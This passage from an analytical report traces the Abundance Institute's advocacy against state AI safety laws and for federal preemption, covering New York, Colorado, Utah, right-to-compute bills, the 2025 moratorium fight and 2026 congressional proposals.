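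The legislature passed the RAISE Act a month later. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its whole text with that of SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The version she signed in December 2025 was close to the California law. The changes removed much of what the critics disliked, but the institute still opposes the law. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

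Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, was mainly about discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. It regulated uses of AI rather than AI models, so the institute's objection probably rests on its belief that existing law is enough. In a set of slides, Barkley recommends a model bill to clarify that anti-discrimination law already applies whatever the technology.

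Colorado repealed the act before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law about telling people when automated tools influence important decisions about them. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The institute wanted the old law gone, but no evidence links it to the repeal.

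### The fight at home in Utah

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House and a former Google employee, introduced HB 286. It used SB 1047's computing threshold but was much closer to SB 53. The bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. Fines would have started at $1 million.

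In an interview with Deseret News (2026), Frazier, the institute's senior fellow, criticised HB 286 and a second Fiefia bill, on chatbots and children. Frazier said AI companies already respond quickly to the market, the bills treated AI as the cause of much deeper mental health problems, and they could violate free speech by controlling what users may learn from a chatbot. Frazier also warned against rules based on "speculative fears" and "a handful of unrepresentative users".

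The free speech argument is much stronger against the second bill, which would have restricted what chatbots could discuss with children, than against HB 286, which mostly required companies to publish documents. "Speculative" is also the wrong word for cases in which the harm has already happened. Fiefia had met a parent who said a chatbot had talked their child through suicide, and OpenAI already faced seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had played a part in suicides. Such cases may be rare, and a court may find that the chatbot was not to blame.

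On 12 February the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. HB 286 had passed a House committee without dissent, but the legislature did not pass it before the session ended in March. Voters seem not to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. In a January poll, more than 90% of Utah voters supported each part of HB 286, though two groups that campaign for AI safety laws paid for the poll.

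The White House's opposition is the obvious explanation for the bill's failure. Cullimore already had doubts in January and thought Utah should keep a "super light touch" on how companies develop AI, which is very close to the institute's position. The institute may well have some influence on legislators in its home state, but nobody has documented any in this case.

The institute likes some of Utah's AI laws. Barkley's slides recommend SB 149, which lets the state's AI office relax rules or penalties for a company while it tests a product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Koopman called a proposed federal version "definitely a Utah model" in Deseret News (2026). The slides also recommend HB 452, which regulates mental health chatbots and requires them to disclose that they are not human, but reject the bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois. The institute will therefore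 accept an ex ante rule if it is narrow and applies to a particular use.

### The right to compute

The institute's main positive proposal for the states is a "right to compute". Montana adopted the first such law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) allows the government to restrict the lawful use of computers only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to limits on free speech, and few laws survive it.

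Barkley promoted the Montana bill in a newspaper article that March, but the bill originated with the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, according to Pluribus News. The Abundance Institute has since tried to spread the idea. In its *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), Barkley urged Ohio legislators to copy Montana's definition of a compelling interest, fearing that a looser one would let regulators justify broad restrictions "in the name of safety or convenience". Montana's examples of such an interest include fraud, harmful synthetic content aimed at children, and the management of AI risks in critical infrastructure.

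Bryce Chinault, the institute's director of state government affairs, supported a similar bill in New Hampshire. He said in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* that it would prevent bans on lawful computing based only on "scale, energy use, or computational intensity", and would make the state justify restrictions by demonstrable harm instead of "speculative risk". This would write into law the institute's principle of waiting for harm before regulating. The bill also targets rules triggered by computing power, as SB 1047's were, although a court might well decide that a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't restrict computing.

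An ordinary statute offers the institute limited protection, because a later legislature can repeal it or make an exception for AI. New Hampshire legislators have also proposed putting the right into the state constitution, which would be much harder to undo. The amendment would need approval from the legislature and two-thirds of voters.

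## What has it asked of Congress and the White House, and what came of it?

Since at least March 2025, the institute has been asking Washington for a federal law that would apply in every state. Through state legislation, it can win a right to compute only one state at a time.

### The patchwork argument

Supporters of federal preemption complain that developers must follow a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February 2025 and expected the total to exceed 1,000.

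California's privacy law lets people demand that companies delete their data, but companies can keep data that another law requires them to keep, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* points out. This exception resolves an apparent conflict with Colorado's AI Act, which would have made a company that sells software for screening job applicants keep hiring data to show that the software didn't discriminate. The company could have kept that data even if an applicant covered by both laws asked for its deletion. Colorado has since repealed its law.

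Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of preemption for examples of state AI laws that contradict each other. Chilson replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. The reporter answered that inconsistency is not contradiction, and Chilson offered no example of a conflict.

Inconsistent laws still cost money, because a company has to work out which definitions cover its product. The American Enterprise Institute's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) counts 19 differing state privacy laws and quotes an unnamed technology executive who doubted that the company could ever be "technically compliant". The burden is lighter for developers of frontier models because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's.

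Chilson's argument about spillover is better. In *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, he told Nicastro that state experiments work only while they stay contained: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His example was California's rules on automated decisions, which he said forced national companies to re-engineer their products. People in Utah then live with rules made by officials they can't vote out. That is a real problem, but California's rules on cars have the same effect, and Congress has chosen to allow many of them.

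Opponents reply that states acted because Congress did not. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Obsolete that industry had also warned of a patchwork over California's 2018 privacy law, and that six years later Congress still hadn't passed a national one. Barkley answers that even imperfect federal language is "far better" than fragmentation, and that state officials' united opposition is "proof" that the country needs preemption. The second argument is unconvincing, since Barkley would presumably have treated their support as evidence too.

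### The AI Action Plan

Chilson and Smith sent their comment on 14 March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. It published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. Besides the review of federal rules and the limits on developers' liability, their main requests fared as follows:

| Request in March 2025 | The plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on when a state's AI laws would cost it federal money | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding |
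| A federal law overriding restrictive state laws | Did not ask Congress for one, and said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws |
| Federal support for lawsuits against state AI laws | Proposed none, but asked the communications regulator whether state AI rules obstruct its work |
| A regulatory sandbox shared by federal agencies | Called for sandboxes around the country |
| More federal data for training AI | Called for better scientific datasets |
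| A renamed, "depoliticized" AI Safety Institute | Kept the body, which the Commerce Department had renamed in June, and gave it frontier models to test for national security risks |
| Faster environmental reviews, and federal land for energy projects | Backed new exemptions from review for data centres, and federal land for data centres and power plants |

The institute got much of what it wanted on energy, data and sandboxes. On state laws, its main concern, it got only the funding condition. The plan also gave more weight to the dangers of frontier models than the comment had. The overlap is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because the White House received more than 10,000 comments, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked for some form of preemption.

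### The ten-year moratorium

Congress can override state laws by replacing them with federal rules. It can also impose a moratorium, which stops states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not federal rules exist. Chilson and Smith's comment allowed for either approach. They suggested banning some kinds of state AI law outright, but also creating a "safe harbor" that would exempt developers from other state and federal requirements if they followed a set of light federal practices.

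In the spring of 2025 the institute backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that included no federal rules. House Republicans had put the ban in their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which passed the House in May by a single vote. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, but its contents must concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, and states that regulated AI models could lose their share.

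The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, accepted this once the text made clear that the condition didn't apply to all of an existing $42 billion broadband fund. Obsolete reported that a state taking any of the new money would still have put its share of the older fund at risk. The institute did not mention this risk in its published response to sceptical Republican governors, a serious omission because they would have had to decide whether to take the money.

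On 25 June Chilson told Bloomberg Government that the ban was not among the bill's ten most controversial provisions, and added, "I think this has a real shot." But at least four Republican senators had already expressed reservations, and the party could lose only three. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a decade "might be a little long". According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, 17 Republican governors had written against the ban. One was Utah's Spencer Cox, who had once appointed Koopman to a state commission.

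Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against unauthorised AI imitations of musicians. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt general laws on matters such as child safety and people's likenesses, as long as those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI warned that this condition would cause lawsuits and fail to protect the laws she cared about. Chilson disagreed, arguing that the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported. The wider exemption did improve their chances, but a rule written to stop AI voice cloning would be easy to challenge as a disproportionate burden on AI.

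Blackburn withdrew from the deal late Monday night, saying the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate voted 99–1 early on 1 July to remove the provision.

*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, an essay by an opponent of the ban, reports that Chilson called the vote "a procedural effort by leadership" to reunite Republicans before the final vote on the bill. He said that leaders had wanted a unanimous vote so that nobody would mistake it for the real count, and that opponents had won "a really close" contest. His account is convincing because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, as Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* noted, and the opponent who wrote the essay accepted it. But the ban's supporters still lost in a chamber that Republicans controlled. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium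 for Now* records that Republicans passed the rest of the bill the same day by 51 to 50, so a few dissenters had great power.

Those dissenters worried mostly about children, musicians, states' rights and favours to large technology companies. Hardly anyone in the debate mentioned catastrophic risk. The institute's argument that fears about AI are speculative therefore did little to address the concerns of the people who defeated the ban.

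Democrats made the consumer protection argument. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who sponsored the removal with Blackburn, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Section 230 shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Forty state attorneys general warned that the original ban would nullify laws against explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated calls. Supporters replied that general laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection would still apply to AI. They would, but legislators often write specific laws to fill gaps left by general ones.

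Opponents also said that when Congress overrides state laws, it normally replaces them with federal ones. Obsolete called preemption without federal rules nearly unprecedented, and the Carnegie Endowment also considers it unusual. The history is more mixed. The 1994 trucking law that Obsolete cited as a federal replacement mostly stopped states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services, and in 1998 Congress temporarily banned state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax. But neither case is a good precedent for suspending state safety laws when no federal ones exist, because federal safety rules for trucks continued and the lack of a tax on internet access put nobody in danger.

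Less than a week after saying the ban had "a real shot", Chilson told Reason that the result was disappointing but not surprising. He said Congress still had "a job to do to establish a federal framework".

### The defence bill and the executive order

Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Members of the House objected in a letter (Matsui, 2025) that cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. The poll is good evidence that most adults oppose having no rules, but a strong federal law would satisfy the same people.

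The attempt failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A draft had leaked in November. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes the order as part of an effort to create a national standard. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and money, much as Chilson and Smith had suggested nine months earlier.

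They had wanted the attorney general to support private lawsuits under the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law. The order went further and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws directly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Such cases are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs, though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

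Chilson and Smith had also named the broadband programme as a source of leverage. Telecompetitor reported that states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to the part of their broadband money not needed to build networks. The order also called for a federal law that would leave in place state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

Little happened at first. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list of onerous laws. The Federal Communications Commission couldn't begin work on a national disclosure standard until that list was published. The paper adds that the Federal Trade Commission, Chilson's old agency, had failed to issue its statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI.

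### From a pause to a national framework

On 28 January 2026 Chilson and 42 others signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress. They signed "on behalf of our respective organizations", so this letter clearly committed the institute. They asked Congress to override "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it writes a national framework, but didn't name the laws or specify how long the override should last. This is in substance another moratorium, though the letter doesn't use that word.

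The signatories argue that a pause would lower prices and protect startups, but large companies evidently want it too. The signatories include officers of the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Chilson told Politico that the institute's donors include "Silicon Valley and Austin types", which could describe both startup founders and large companies.

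AEI's article argues that a pause on state laws would make Congress act, because members could no longer point to the states as an excuse for doing nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared the opposite in 2025, writing that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Amodei's worry seems better founded, because companies that have already got rid of state laws have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange, and Congress could extend the pause when it ran out.

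By March the institute was supporting preemption tied to a national standard. Chilson signed a letter published by Independent Women (2026) that urged Congress to adopt the White House's new legislative framework. The letter blames a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists" for state bills, but accepts that states should keep enforcing laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. This addresses part of the objection that had defeated the moratorium.

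In June Chilson went further and asked for a federal law on frontier safety. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut them off for everyone. Two days later Chilson attacked the government's decision in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, written with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024 (Chilson and Thierer, 2026). They called for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

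This was a change for the institute, which had listed California's SB 53 among the laws "not to follow". Chilson and Thierer still oppose licensing, and they don't say which duties their framework would contain. But by making this complaint, they concede that when no law sets the rules, companies may face arbitrary orders from officials instead of the freedom to innovate. Later that month, Chilson cited the post in written testimony, Chilson (2026), for a House hearing on bills about open-source AI, robotics and other technologies.

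### The bills of 2026

Congress already had a detailed proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released on 4 June. Obernolte had said in February 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing", but he later supported the moratorium, which offered no federal rules in place of the state laws it targeted. The new draft came closer to his original principle. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, ArcaMax reported. In exchange, developers of the most powerful systems would face transparency duties and independent audits by licensed verifiers, according to *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026).

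Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) reported that more than 130 unions, consumer organisations and other groups asked Congress to reject the draft because it would stop states from enforcing their own safeguards. Some industry groups also opposed it.

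The institute is not known to have taken a position on the draft. The draft includes the temporary preemption that Chilson requested in January, but it would also require audits, which he had opposed in New York. Preemption may also change less than either side expects. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, finds that fears of losing most state AI law don't match what states are enacting. If most state laws would survive preemption, much of the patchwork would remain.

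By September, Congress looked unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the midterm elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and a colleague condemned it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Chilson is not known to have commented on the bill, but he would almost certainly agree with them, since he had already called Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals authoritarian.

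In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It was also much milder than the government licensing before release that Chilson and Thierer had predicted in June that Anthropic would propose. The institute's view of the draft is unknown, but requiring the government to meet a stated standard in court resembles the "rule of law" that Chilson and Thierer had asked for.

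Trump's statements that autumn gave both sides some support. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The institute is not known to have responded to any of this. His statement to foreign leaders is close to its own views, but a task force run by an intelligence chief fits badly with Chilson's warning in June against letting national security officials take over AI policy.

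No preemption law had passed by early December. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the elections, Londono (2026) describes new members eager for strict AI laws and a president likely to veto them. Londono sees room between them for a light federal law. Such a law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Abundance Institute and its allies will have to offer federal requirements that Democrats consider worth losing the state ones for.
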